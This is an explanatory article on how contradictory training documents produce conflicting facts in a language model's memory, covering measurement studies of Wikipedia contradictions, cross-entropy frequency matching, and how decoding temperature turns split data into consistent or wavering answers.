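# Contradictory Training Data and Conflicting Facts in a Language Model's Memory

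## What it means for a model's memory to hold conflicting facts

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of documents, which often contradict each other. Suppose some documents give the birthplace of an invented chemist, Irène Maubert, as Lyon, and others give it as Geneva. A user asks a model trained on these documents, "Where was Irène Maubert born?", and it answers Lyon. The user then opens a new conversation and asks, "Which city is Irène Maubert a native of?", and it answers Geneva. Both questions are about the same fact, and nothing inside the model changed between them. Researchers call this an intra-memory conflict, which means that the model holds incompatible answers to one question. The conflict becomes visible when the model's answer changes but the meaning of the question does not.

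In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) generated short Wikipedia-style biographies of fictional people much like Maubert. They made two biographies for each of 1,000 people, differing only in the university or the employer, and one for each of another 1,000. They then trained four existing models further on the mixture. This design let them know exactly which facts conflicted across the documents, which is usually not possible with real facts. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, could not search the training documents of the models they studied, so they used the number of times editors had changed each fact on Wikidata, a public database, as a stand-in for disagreement.

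### From documents to an answer

The collection of documents a model is trained on is its training corpus. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, so that the token that actually follows becomes slightly more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly available weights, has roughly 600 billion parameters.

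A model's parametric knowledge of Irène Maubert is what it can state about her without help from the user's text. Training stores this knowledge in the same parameters as grammar and spelling, rather than writing each fact to its own entry. The model expresses it as a probability distribution. After the words "Irène Maubert was born in", a model might give Lyon a probability of 0.6 and Geneva 0.4, if we ignore all other continuations. When an answer takes several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

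Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads over the possible answers. It is H = −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits, where p is the probability of each answer. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.97 bits. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.08 bits, because one answer has almost all the probability. A model that spread its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays would have an entropy of 8.5 bits.

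A model's answer depends on both its probability distribution and the rule for choosing tokens from it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. With 0.6 on Lyon and 0.4 on Geneva, greedy decoding produces Lyon every time, while sampling produces Geneva in about four attempts out of ten. The same model, with the same parameters, could therefore appear consistent or confused depending on the rule. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate small changes in the distribution. If one wording of the question yields 0.52 for Lyon and another yields 0.48, with the rest on Geneva, the answer changes from Lyon to Geneva.

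Training on the corpus produces a base model, which only continues text. Developers then put it through post-training, a second stage that turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Most people use only the assistant. Its answers reflect both stages, so it may answer firmly even when the base model's probabilities were divided between conflicting claims.

### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

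The usual classification comes from *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey that divides conflicts by where the two competing claims are located.

In a context-memory conflict, text in the prompt contradicts the knowledge stored in the model's parameters. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, give the example of a model that learned in training that Andy Jassy was chief executive of Amazon Web Services and then receives a document naming Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024. Such conflicts still cause errors in strong models. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge and disregard an accompanying passage. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 71.8% when the passage made an implausible contrary claim, and 33.7% when the contrary claim was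 plausible.

An inter-context conflict is entirely within the prompt, as when a search tool fetches two web pages that disagree and passes both to the model. An intra-memory conflict is entirely within the model's parameters, as with Maubert. Intra-memory conflict is harder to study than the other two because the contradiction is spread over billions of numbers, so an experimenter can't write and inspect it like a passage in a prompt. The survey's list of datasets reflects this difficulty, with five for context-memory conflict, five for inter-context conflict and one, containing 328 items, for intra-memory conflict.

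The labels vary across the literature. In *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier survey, "internal conflict" means a clash between the model and a retrieved document, called a context-memory conflict above, and the survey's scheme does not include conflict within the parameters. *ConflictBank* (2024), which introduced a large test set, divides conflicts into "retrieved" and "embedded", and only the embedded ones are intra-memory. The three-way division has lasted better, and both *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) adopt it.

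### One term with two uses

The phrase "intra-memory conflict" has a more serious ambiguity, which appears even in the survey that popularized it. In their chapter on the subject, Xu and colleagues define it as a condition in which models respond differently to inputs that have the same meaning but different wording. Anyone can check for this behaviour by asking a model questions. In their introduction, however, they attribute the differing responses to conflicting knowledge embedded in the parameters, which they say results from inconsistencies in the training data. Questioning a model cannot directly establish this causal explanation.

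Later authors have used the term in one sense or the other, and sometimes in both. Marjanović and colleagues apply it to conflicting knowledge in the parameters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, instead defines the conflict by contradictory representations of a fact in the training data. *MillStone* (2025) describes it as "divergence between different pieces of learned knowledge". Pham and colleagues first describe the conflict as inconsistent information encoded in the parameters and later, in their review of earlier work, as different responses to similar inputs.

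Two hypotheses link disagreement among training documents to inconsistent answers: that the model's parameters hold both claims, and that holding both makes its answers vary. Xu and colleagues list two causes of inconsistent answers that need no disagreement in the corpus: random sampling and knowledge editing, a family of techniques for changing a single fact in a finished model. An edit may take effect under some wordings and fail under others. They also report an experiment in which GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers to 13% of commonsense questions after rewording. That figure alone does not establish how many of those questions had conflicting answers in the training documents.

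### Wavering without a split corpus, and steadiness despite one

A model can give different answers to the same question because it never learned the fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The model had probably learned what a birthday looks like but not this particular one, since it is unlikely that three groups of documents each gave him a different wrong date. The researchers also asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, and disagreement among sources could not explain the error.

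Kalai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such cases. They argue that for arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from a pattern, a base model's rate of false answers should be at least about as high as the fraction of those facts that occur only once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Since a fact that appears once has nothing to contradict it, and the argument assumes a corpus free of errors, it applies to wavering that conflicting documents did not cause.

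Entropy alone does not separate the two situations because, as Marjanović and colleagues point out, missing information and competing information both flatten the distribution. A model asked to choose between Lyon and Geneva may put 0.5 on each because it has no information about Maubert, or because it learned from documents that divide evenly. The entropy is one bit in both cases. Their results support this concern. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and computed the entropy over the groups, known as semantic entropy. It tracked neither the popularity of a fact's subject nor the number of edits to the fact, and they suggested that accidental word associations, or overlaps between facts in the model's memory, might also produce inconsistent answers.

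A model can also answer consistently even though its training data was split. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports on small and medium-sized models trained from scratch on mathematics problems. In the main corpora, each problem appeared exactly twice, once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would favour neither solution, but the trained models tended to favour the correct one. Someone who only questioned such a model and got the same answer each time would have no reason to suspect that half of its training documents contradicted that answer.

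*The One-Word Census* (2026), a survey of 105 models, gives less direct evidence for the same conclusion. It collected one-word answers in 96 categories, and in 28 of them a single answer made up at least 80% of all replies. Sahara made up 99% in its category. If the models had chosen among the available answers in proportion to how common each word is in text, the leading answer would have averaged 12% of replies, but it averaged 63%. The comparison is only suggestive for facts like a birthplace, because these questions have no single right answer and a word's general frequency is not the same as the number of documents that offer it as an answer. It does show that uniform answers are poor evidence that the training data agreed.

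A single answer, steady or not, also doesn't reveal what the parameters contain. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) started with facts that a model stated correctly under two wordings, then argued for a false correction until the model's answer changed. They tested 46 such cases in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. When they repeated the question with the whole argument still in the conversation, the model answered correctly 16 times. When they replaced the argument with a neutral exchange, it answered correctly 42 times. The parameters were identical throughout, but an observer who saw only the first condition would have concluded that the model had mostly lost these facts or had never had them. The effect did not hold up statistically in the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested, but one clear case is enough to show that we can't safely infer what a model has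 stored from what it answers. Dutta and colleagues likewise say that they measure responses under stated conditions, and that identifying an internal representation takes separate evidence.

Sun and colleagues try to get closer to what a model stores by using a stricter test. They count a claim as one of the model's beliefs only if, with greedy decoding, the model's answers support it under every wording they try and reject the alternatives. This test removes most lucky guesses but is less informative about disagreement, since a model that assigns 0.7 probability to Lyon and 0.3 to Geneva under every wording could pass.

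### What the model might have kept

Suppose 100 documents state Maubert's birthplace, 70 as Lyon and 30 as Geneva. After training, the model may give the two answers probabilities close to 0.7 and 0.3, a result known as frequency matching. It may instead give Lyon nearly all the probability, which is a collapse onto the majority. Or its answer may depend on the setting, so that a question phrased like an encyclopaedia entry produces Lyon and one phrased like a newspaper obituary produces Geneva. The table shows what an experimenter would expect to see in each case, and in the case where the model learned nothing about Maubert.

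| What the model kept | Greedy decoding | Repeated sampling | Change of wording or setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disagreement | Lyon | Lyon about 7 times in 10, Geneva about 3 | Little effect |
| Only the commonest answer | Lyon | Lyon nearly every time | Little effect |
| Different answers for different settings | Lyon or Geneva, depending on the setting | Mostly one city within each setting | The answer switches |
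| Nothing about this fact | Some plausible city | Often several cities, including ones no document mentions | Unpredictable |

These are pure cases, and a real model could combine them, for example by leaning towards Lyon in every setting but much more strongly in some. The first two rows look identical under greedy decoding, so researchers who record a single answer per question cannot distinguish a model that kept the minority claim from one that lost it. To tell them apart, researchers need the probabilities themselves or many samples, taken under several wordings, and they need to know how the documents were divided between the claims.

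## Kinds of contradiction in training text and how common they are

Documents can disagree about Irène Maubert's birthplace because a biographer misread a parish register, a hoaxer invented a city, or two chemists shared the name. The reason determines whether the question has a single right answer, and therefore how a good model should respond.

### Six origins of disagreement

Many contradictions come from errors. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, found that the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age as 29 in 1936. Costa's article gives his birth date as February 1902, which would make him 34. At most one of these ages can be right, and a good model should give the correct one without presenting the other as a rival view.

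A deliberate falsehood also leaves one right answer. If a hoaxer changed Maubert's birthplace to Monaco in an online biography, the model should still give the true city. Intent matters mainly because it affects how often a claim appears, since someone who wants others to believe it can post it on hundreds of pages. Natural examples are scarce in the research. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), expert annotators classified the disagreements among Google results for 458 questions and found misinformation in only five. That category doesn't require intent. In the published example, one page gives 30 May 2017 as the release date of a season of the television series *Prison Break*. The season premiered on 4 April and ended on 30 May, so the error looks accidental. The five cases don't show how common misinformation is on the web, because the researchers picked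 questions likely to produce conflicts and search engines rank unreliable pages lower.

Other sources conflict because the correct answer has changed over time. A Google search for how many countries recognize same-sex marriage returned pages giving 35, 37 and 38, depending on the date of the page. Such a question has one right answer at any given date, and a good model should give the latest and perhaps mention that older sources differ.

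In a real dispute, informed people disagree. Some pages in the same collection describe intermittent fasting as an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes, while others advise people with diabetes against it. Further research may settle that question, but people may never agree on others, such as whether humans are fundamentally good. In both cases, Cattan and colleagues want the model to describe the disagreement neutrally.

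The remaining two origins produce statements that only appear to conflict. In Liu and Roth's example, the name George Washington can refer to the first president of the United States or to a jazz trombonist born in 1907. There is a right answer for each man, and the model should make clear which one it means. Differences of definition or precision can also make compatible statements look contradictory. The question "When did Toyota first come?" produced 1933, 1937 and 1955 because the pages referred to different events in the company's history. Populations of 4.8 million and 5 million may be the same figure before and after rounding. Cattan and colleagues test for such cases by asking whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers at once. In their collection, 115 questions had compatible answers, the same number as had conflicting opinions or research findings.

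### How two datasets divide the same ground

The datasets that researchers use to study conflicting knowledge cover only some of these origins.

| Origin | Single right answer? | Category in *ConflictBank* | Category in the dataset of Marjanović and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Yes | Misinformation | None |
| Deliberate falsehood | Yes | Misinformation | None; a filter drops likely vandalism |
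| Changed fact | One for each date | Temporal | Temporal |
| Real dispute | Unsettled, or none | None | Disputable |
| Two people with one name | One for each person | Semantic | None |
| Definition or precision | One for each definition | Semantic, but only in principle | None; a filter drops paraphrases |

The contradictions in *ConflictBank* are all artificial. The dataset starts with facts from Wikidata, keeping only one value where the database lists several, which removes any natural disagreement. Part of each fact is then replaced. A misinformation conflict has a wrong value. A temporal conflict adds a future date, as in a claim that Elon Musk is chief executive of Google in 2035. A semantic conflict describes a different person with the same name, such as another Elon Musk who studied at Carnegie Mellon University. A language model wrote supporting passages for the claims, yielding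 about 7.5 million pairs of claim and passage, enough to train models on controlled mixtures of true and altered text. The number of examples in each category depends on how the dataset was built, so it does not show how often such conflicts occur.

Marjanović and colleagues built a dataset from real editing histories. A fact is static if nobody has edited its value on Wikidata, and temporal if it has more than one edit. Disputable facts come from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects, where one editor changed a word and another changed it back. The dataset has about 2,500 static questions, 2,495 temporal ones and 694 disputable ones. Edit counts are only a rough guide to why a fact has conflicting values, because correcting a mistake adds to the count just as recording a player's new football club does. Some of the temporal facts may therefore be errors that someone later fixed. Static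 facts could also have competing values elsewhere on the web.

### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

Semnani and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of how common contradictions are in a real training source. They worked with atomic facts, short self-contained statements that each carry one piece of information, from a 1 November 2024 copy of English Wikipedia.

Their system, CLAIRE, starts with one fact and looks for a passage in another article that contradicts it. At each step, a language model can search Wikipedia again, write a note distinguishing people or things with similar names, or explain a technical term. Ordinary fact-checking might stop at a supporting passage, but CLAIRE keeps searching because another passage may contradict the fact. It then gives the fact a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to conflict with the evidence, and a person reviews the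 suspicious cases.

The researchers drew 700 facts uniformly at random from the encyclopedia. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them as potentially inconsistent, and the researchers confirmed 23 by hand. Those 23 are 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. Across the whole encyclopedia, a rate of 1.6% to 5.0% would mean that between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts are inconsistent.

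Human reviewers rejected almost half of the flagged facts. In separate tests, CLAIRE and simpler systems often confused people with the same name. For example, one article mentions a Jonathan Browning born in 1859, and another mentions a Jonathan Browning born in 1805, who was apparently his father. The systems also mistook rounding, translated titles and facts from different dates for contradictions.

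The researchers call 3.3% a lower bound because one passage is enough to prove a contradiction, but proving that there is none would mean checking the rest of Wikipedia. Any contradiction that CLAIRE missed therefore counted as agreement, and it probably missed some. On a test set of facts labelled by people, it scored 75.1% on a measure equivalent to picking the inconsistent fact from a random pair of one inconsistent and one consistent fact, where guessing would score 50%. Its search also excluded the fact's own article, so it did not look for articles that contradict themselves. The term "lower bound" accounts only for these omissions, and the sample could by chance have contained a larger share of inconsistent facts than Wikipedia does, so the cautious minimum is 1.6%.

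The estimate isn't an error rate either, since the sampled fact may be the correct one of the two. It also doesn't measure the answer share, the fraction of documents supporting each answer. A fact that a thousand passages support and one contradicts counts the same as a fact on which Wikipedia is evenly split, although the two could affect training very differently.

Contradictions also affect the tests that researchers build from Wikipedia. FEVEROUS is a set of claims for testing fact-checking systems, each labelled by whether Wikipedia supports it. Applying the same method, Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% (±0.5 points) of the claims labelled as supported were involved in inconsistencies. One concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table in another article dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. An annotator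 who had consulted that table could have labelled the claim as refuted. In AmbigQA, a question-answering dataset, 4.0% (±1.1 points) of the examples contradicted something in Wikipedia.

The researchers assembled 955 labelled facts, of which 331 (34.7%) were inconsistent. They deliberately selected suspicious facts, so this share is not a natural rate. Numbers accounted for 54.7% of the inconsistencies, and in 23.0% of all cases the two figures differed by a single unit, often a year. Differences of definition made up 10.6%. These categories describe the form of a contradiction more than its origin, so a conflicting year might be a typing mistake or reflect disagreement among historians.

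CLAIRE also helped Wikipedia editors. Eight experienced editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight reported greater confidence. The researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so editors might gain less on ordinary pages. False alarms annoyed some participants, one of whom complained that the system treated Palladian and Georgian architecture as mutually exclusive.

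### Contradictions that editors had already marked

Wikipedia's editors mark many contradictions by adding a warning tag to the article. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) used these tags to collect real cases. The researchers checked 261 tags and found only 130 still valid, so the number of tags is a poor measure of how many contradictions Wikipedia contains. From the valid tags they wrote 253 test cases, each with a question, two contradictory passages and the answer each passage supports.

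In 161 cases the contradiction is explicit, as when one passage gives the number of monks who know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse as three and another as two. The other 92 cases, or 36%, are implicit, so a reader has to infer the contradiction. In one of them, the first passage gives the number of survivors from the sinking of the *Lusitania*, and the second reports 1,195 deaths among 1,959 people, which implies a different number of survivors, 764. A search for competing survivor counts would miss the second passage because the figure 764 never appears in it.

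Models also did worse on implicit contradictions. When the prompt included both passages and an instruction to watch for contradictions, Meta's Llama 3 70B properly reported both answers in 60.0% of explicit cases and 17.6% of implicit ones. That experiment tested reading rather than memory, but Hou and colleagues also observe that people who prepare Wikipedia as training data usually strip out the editors' warning tags, so models learn from the contradictory passages without them.

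### From copied sentences to the whole web

In *Identifying Duplicate and Contradictory Information in Wikipedia*, Weissman, Ayhan and colleagues (2014) searched 135.8 million sentences for near-duplicates and sorted a random sample of 2,094 clusters by hand. In 121 of them, or 5.8%, almost identical sentences gave contradictory facts, which the researchers called factual drift. For example, two articles described Bulgaria before its defeat in 1913 in nearly the same words, but one gave the population as 7 million and the other as 4.5 million. Often, someone had copied a sentence into a second article and an editor later updated only one copy. The 5.8% is a share of clusters, not of facts, so it isn't comparable to the 3.3%.

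There appears to be no comparable estimate from 2025 or 2026 for text crawled from the web. The nearest figure is from *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), in which Liu, Ning and colleagues took questions from AmbigQA that should have only one answer and retrieved up to ten Google results for each. About 25% of the questions had results that supported different answers. This is much higher than the 4.0% that Semnani and colleagues found when they compared AmbigQA with Wikipedia, but the web's lower reliability may not explain the whole difference. Liu and colleagues counted any two different answers as a conflict, even if the texts did not strictly contradict each other. One person judged each question, and an expert check of 50 found only moderate to substantial agreement about which had conflicts. Search results are also a ranked selection of pages, unlike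 a raw crawl.

A complete count of contradictions is hard because it requires comparing every pair of documents, and n documents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) point out in *No More Free Lunch* that 100 documents form 4,950 pairs, whereas finding a single fact among them takes at most 100 checks. A billion documents would form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, which would take a computer nearly 16,000 years to check at a million pairs a second. Giving a model many documents at once doesn't easily solve this problem. Singhal and colleagues trained a small model on ten tasks that require such comparisons, including finding contradictions, and its average score fell from 0.851 to 0.511 as the text grew from about 2,000 to 32,000 tokens.

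Researchers can save work by comparing only similar texts. Weissman and colleagues gave each sentence several short codes computed from its overlapping 12-character pieces, and grouped sentences that shared a code. Two sentences with 90% of their pieces in common had about a 99% chance of being grouped, and the whole search took 25 minutes on 16 machines. By the same formula, sentences with half their pieces in common would have about a 1% chance, so the method misses most contradictions in independently written text. Comparing meaning instead of spelling helps somewhat. *CaseFacts* (2026), a legal fact-checking benchmark, sampled pairs of claims at different levels of similarity and found contradictions concentrated among the most similar. But a search for similar meaning also returns many passages that agree. *SparseCL* (2024) identifies this as a weakness of ordinary similarity search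 and proposes a search method designed for contradictions.

Researchers can estimate how common contradictions are without comparing every pair of statements, as they did with a sample of 700 Wikipedia facts. A similar study of the web would still have to search billions of pages for each sampled fact, and every contradiction it missed would lower the estimate. Reviewers would also have to decide whether pages that seem to conflict are about the same thing, for example whether two undated pages about an Irène Maubert describe the same woman.

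## What next-word training does with incompatible statements

Training doesn't show a model which of two contradictory documents is right. Each document that gives Irène Maubert's birthplace as Lyon makes the model more likely to predict Lyon, and each that gives Geneva makes it less likely to. We can calculate where these opposing adjustments balance. In the simplest case, the model can learn any probabilities, and 100 documents contain "Irène Maubert was born in", followed by Lyon in 70 and Geneva in 30.

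### Why the loss is lowest at the documents' own shares

The training procedure measures error with the cross-entropy loss. For one prediction this is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.693, and 0.01 costs 4.605. The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. If the model gives Lyon a probability of q and Geneva the remaining 1 − q, the average loss over the 100 documents is:

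L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so that point is the minimum, with a loss of 0.611 nats. An even split gives a loss of 0.693, and a model that puts 0.99 on Lyon has a loss of 1.389, more than twice the minimum.

Too much confidence in Lyon increases the total loss because the loss on a document rises steeply as the probability of its answer approaches zero. Raising Lyon's probability from 0.7 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.347 nats on each Lyon document, or about 24 nats over all 70, but raises it by 3.401 nats on each Geneva document, or about 102 nats over all 30. If the model gave Lyon a probability of exactly 1, a single Geneva document would make the loss infinite.

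The same balance appears in the individual training steps. Before it produces probabilities, a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token. A Lyon document pushes Lyon's logit up in proportion to 1 − q, and a Geneva document pushes it down in proportion to q. At q = 0.7, the 70 upward pushes of 0.3 total 21, as do the 30 downward pushes of 0.7, so they cancel. At q = 0.99, the upward pushes total 0.7 and the downward ones 29.7, so training would move the model back towards the documents' split.

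With more than two answers, write pᵢ for the share of documents that give answer i and qᵢ for the model's probability. The loss then separates into two parts:

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first part is the entropy of the documents, which the model can't change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the documents' shares. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match exactly, so frequency matching gives the lowest possible loss. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses this decomposition to argue that next-word training makes a model's probabilities follow the frequencies in its data.

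*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) states that, for a whole corpus, the ideal probability of a token after a given context is the number of times the token follows that context divided by the number of times the context occurs. This formula does not depend on whether the text is true. If the 70 Lyon documents were all copies of one mistaken web page, the ideal probabilities would still be 0.7 and 0.3.

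The context in this formula is the exact preceding text, but real documents vary in their wording. Suppose ten of the 100 documents say "Maubert, a native of", and six of those ten continue with Geneva. The ideal probability of Geneva after that phrase is 0.6, even though Lyon is much more common overall. A model will give 70/30 under every wording only if it has learned to treat the wordings as equivalent, which the loss does not strictly require.

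### From probabilities to answers

If a model has learned the 70/30 split perfectly, greedy decoding still produces only Lyon. With sampling, two independent answers differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and ten are all Lyon only about 3% of the time.

Most systems let developers choose something between these extremes with a setting called temperature, written T. It changes each probability as follows:

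pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

This is equivalent to dividing the logits by T before converting them to probabilities. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Lower temperatures favour the leading answer, and as T approaches zero the result becomes greedy decoding. At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability and rescales the results, so Lyon gets 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%. The last column of the table shows a different case, in which 40 documents give Lyon and 20 each give Geneva, Turin and Grenoble.

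| Temperature | Lyon, with documents split 70/30 | Two samples differ (70/30) | Lyon, with documents split 40/20/20/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% | 48% | 32.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 42% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 26% | 57.1% |
| 0.25 | 96.7% | 6% | 84.2% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the four-way case, greedy decoding always produces Lyon because it has more support than any single rival, although 60% of the documents contradict it. At a temperature of 0.5, Lyon appears in most samples, so an observer could easily conclude that most of the documents supported it.

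Greedy decoding can miss even the most common answer, because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose 40 documents give Lyon, 30 give Saint-Étienne and 30 give Saint-Malo, and both longer names start with the token "Saint". "Saint" then has a probability of 0.6, so the model chooses it over Lyon and goes on to name one of the two towns, each of which appears in fewer documents than Lyon.

### The prompt as a clue to the source

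So far the 100 documents have formed a single pool. Suppose instead that 65 of them are news articles, of which 60 give Lyon and 5 give Geneva, and the other 35 are reference works, of which 10 give Lyon and 25 give Geneva. The totals are still 70 and 30, but the two kinds of source disagree. A prompt that resembles one kind more than the other should change the answer:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(source type | prompt) · p(answer | source type, prompt)

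The sum is over the types of source. The first factor is the probability that text like the prompt comes from that type, and the second is how often that type gives the answer. If the prompt is clearly written like news, Lyon has a probability of 60/65, or 92%. If it is clearly written like a reference work, Lyon has a probability of 10/35, or 29%, and greedy decoding produces Geneva. If the prompt contains no clue, the weights are 0.65 and 0.35, and Lyon has its original probability of 70%.

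Greedy decoding switches from Lyon to Geneva when the probability of a news source falls below about 34%. A single phrase in the prompt can be enough to cause the switch. If the phrase is four times as common in reference works as in news, it lowers the probability of a news source from 65% to 32% and the probability of Lyon to 49%. The user may have chosen the phrase for its tone, without knowing that it affects the answer.

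Learning these cues lowers the model's training loss. A model that ignores the source can't get below 0.611 nats on the birthplace. One that always recognizes the source can reach 0.271 nats on the news articles and 0.598 on the reference works, for an average of 0.386. The text doesn't have to name the source, as long as the words before the birthplace are enough to identify it.

The formula is a rule of probability and holds for any corpus, but whether neural networks learn to follow it is an empirical question. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of statements, the second believed another, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 training documents listed ten statements by one unidentified author. Andreas trained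 a small network on these documents and used it to generate new ones. Of the new documents, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author and 33% with the second, while 36% mixed the two sets of statements as only the third kind would. The generated documents therefore reproduced the roughly equal shares of the three kinds of author, and each document was usually consistent with one author's beliefs.

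Andreas could also identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state after five statements. When he set the initial state to the average state for the first type of author, 89% of the generated statements came from that author's set. He concludes that we should not expect such a model as a whole to hold a belief about a disputed statement, because the beliefs belong to the authors it imitates. His encyclopedia was much tidier than web text, where authors don't fall into three types and a short question may contain little evidence of its source.

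*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses similar reasoning to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In this account, the model infers a hidden property shared by the whole document and predicts text that fits it. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) writes this as the same weighted sum, with "concepts" in place of source types.

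### When imitation works like a vote

If the sources make different mistakes, favouring the most common answer can make a model more accurate than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this effect and worked out when it occurs. They treat the training data as the work of k experts, where expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y | x). If all experts contribute equally, the model minimises its loss by reproducing their average, (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x).

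Sampling from that average at temperature 1 can't beat the best expert, because the model's expected score is simply the mean of the experts' scores. Lowering the temperature moves probability to the answer with the highest average, as if the experts had voted. (The temperature formula that Zhang and colleagues print has probabilities where logits normally stand. It would give Lyon 69% at T = 0.5 instead of 84.5%, but it also becomes greedy decoding as T approaches zero, so the argument still holds.)

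They tested the idea on chess by training models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a maximum rating. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500. At a temperature of 1, the models did not outperform the players they were trained on. Lowering the temperature helped mainly by avoiding serious blunders in a few positions, and it raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move.

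A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not exceed that rating at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training games, in which the moves were less diverse than in those of the two weaker groups. That explanation is plausible, but stronger players also make fewer mistakes for a vote to remove, and a comparison of three groups cannot separate the two effects.

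Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the experiment to conflicting facts, which are much closer to Maubert's case. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and created simulated experts who each knew only some of those facts. Where an expert lacked a fact, they substituted a random wrong one of the same type, such as the wrong country. They then trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, greedy decoding gave the correct answer more than 80% of the time. At temperature 1, accuracy stayed close to the experts' own level, as expected from frequency matching.

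A correct answer with 20% support can still be the most common one if the other 80% is scattered. If each expert's errors are spread evenly over m wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 0.8/m of the documents on average, so the correct answer leads when m is greater than four. With ten wrong answers, each would appear in about 8 documents out of 100, compared with 20 for the correct answer. The number of experts also matters, because in a small group two or three could easily make the same mistake by chance.

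The vote is wrong when a wrong answer has the largest share, which happens most easily when the sources make the same mistake. If 40 documents are right and 60 repeat one popular misconception, greedy decoding will always produce the misconception. With only two candidate answers, every error is the same wrong answer, so the vote is right only if most of the documents are. If Maubert was in fact born in Geneva, a model with the 70/30 split gives the right answer 30% of the time at temperature 1, 15.5% at 0.5 and never under greedy decoding.

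*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the same failure in an explicit vote among whole models. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

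A model need not learn a shared misconception if the people who know a subject also write most of the text about it. Abreu and colleagues modelled this by giving each expert a specialism and making experts less likely to write about facts outside it. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was almost perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. In the source formula, this means that the sources that were right had the greatest weight on each question. This can fail when the more reliable sources are outnumbered. In the Lyon and Geneva example, the 35 reference works may well be more reliable than the 65 news articles, but they have less weight because there are fewer of them.

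### Why real models miss the ideal

The derivation assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the best one. Neither assumption is true of a real network, and controlled experiments have found departures from frequency matching in both directions. All of this concerns base models, because post-training can reward confident guesses and so concentrate the probabilities further.

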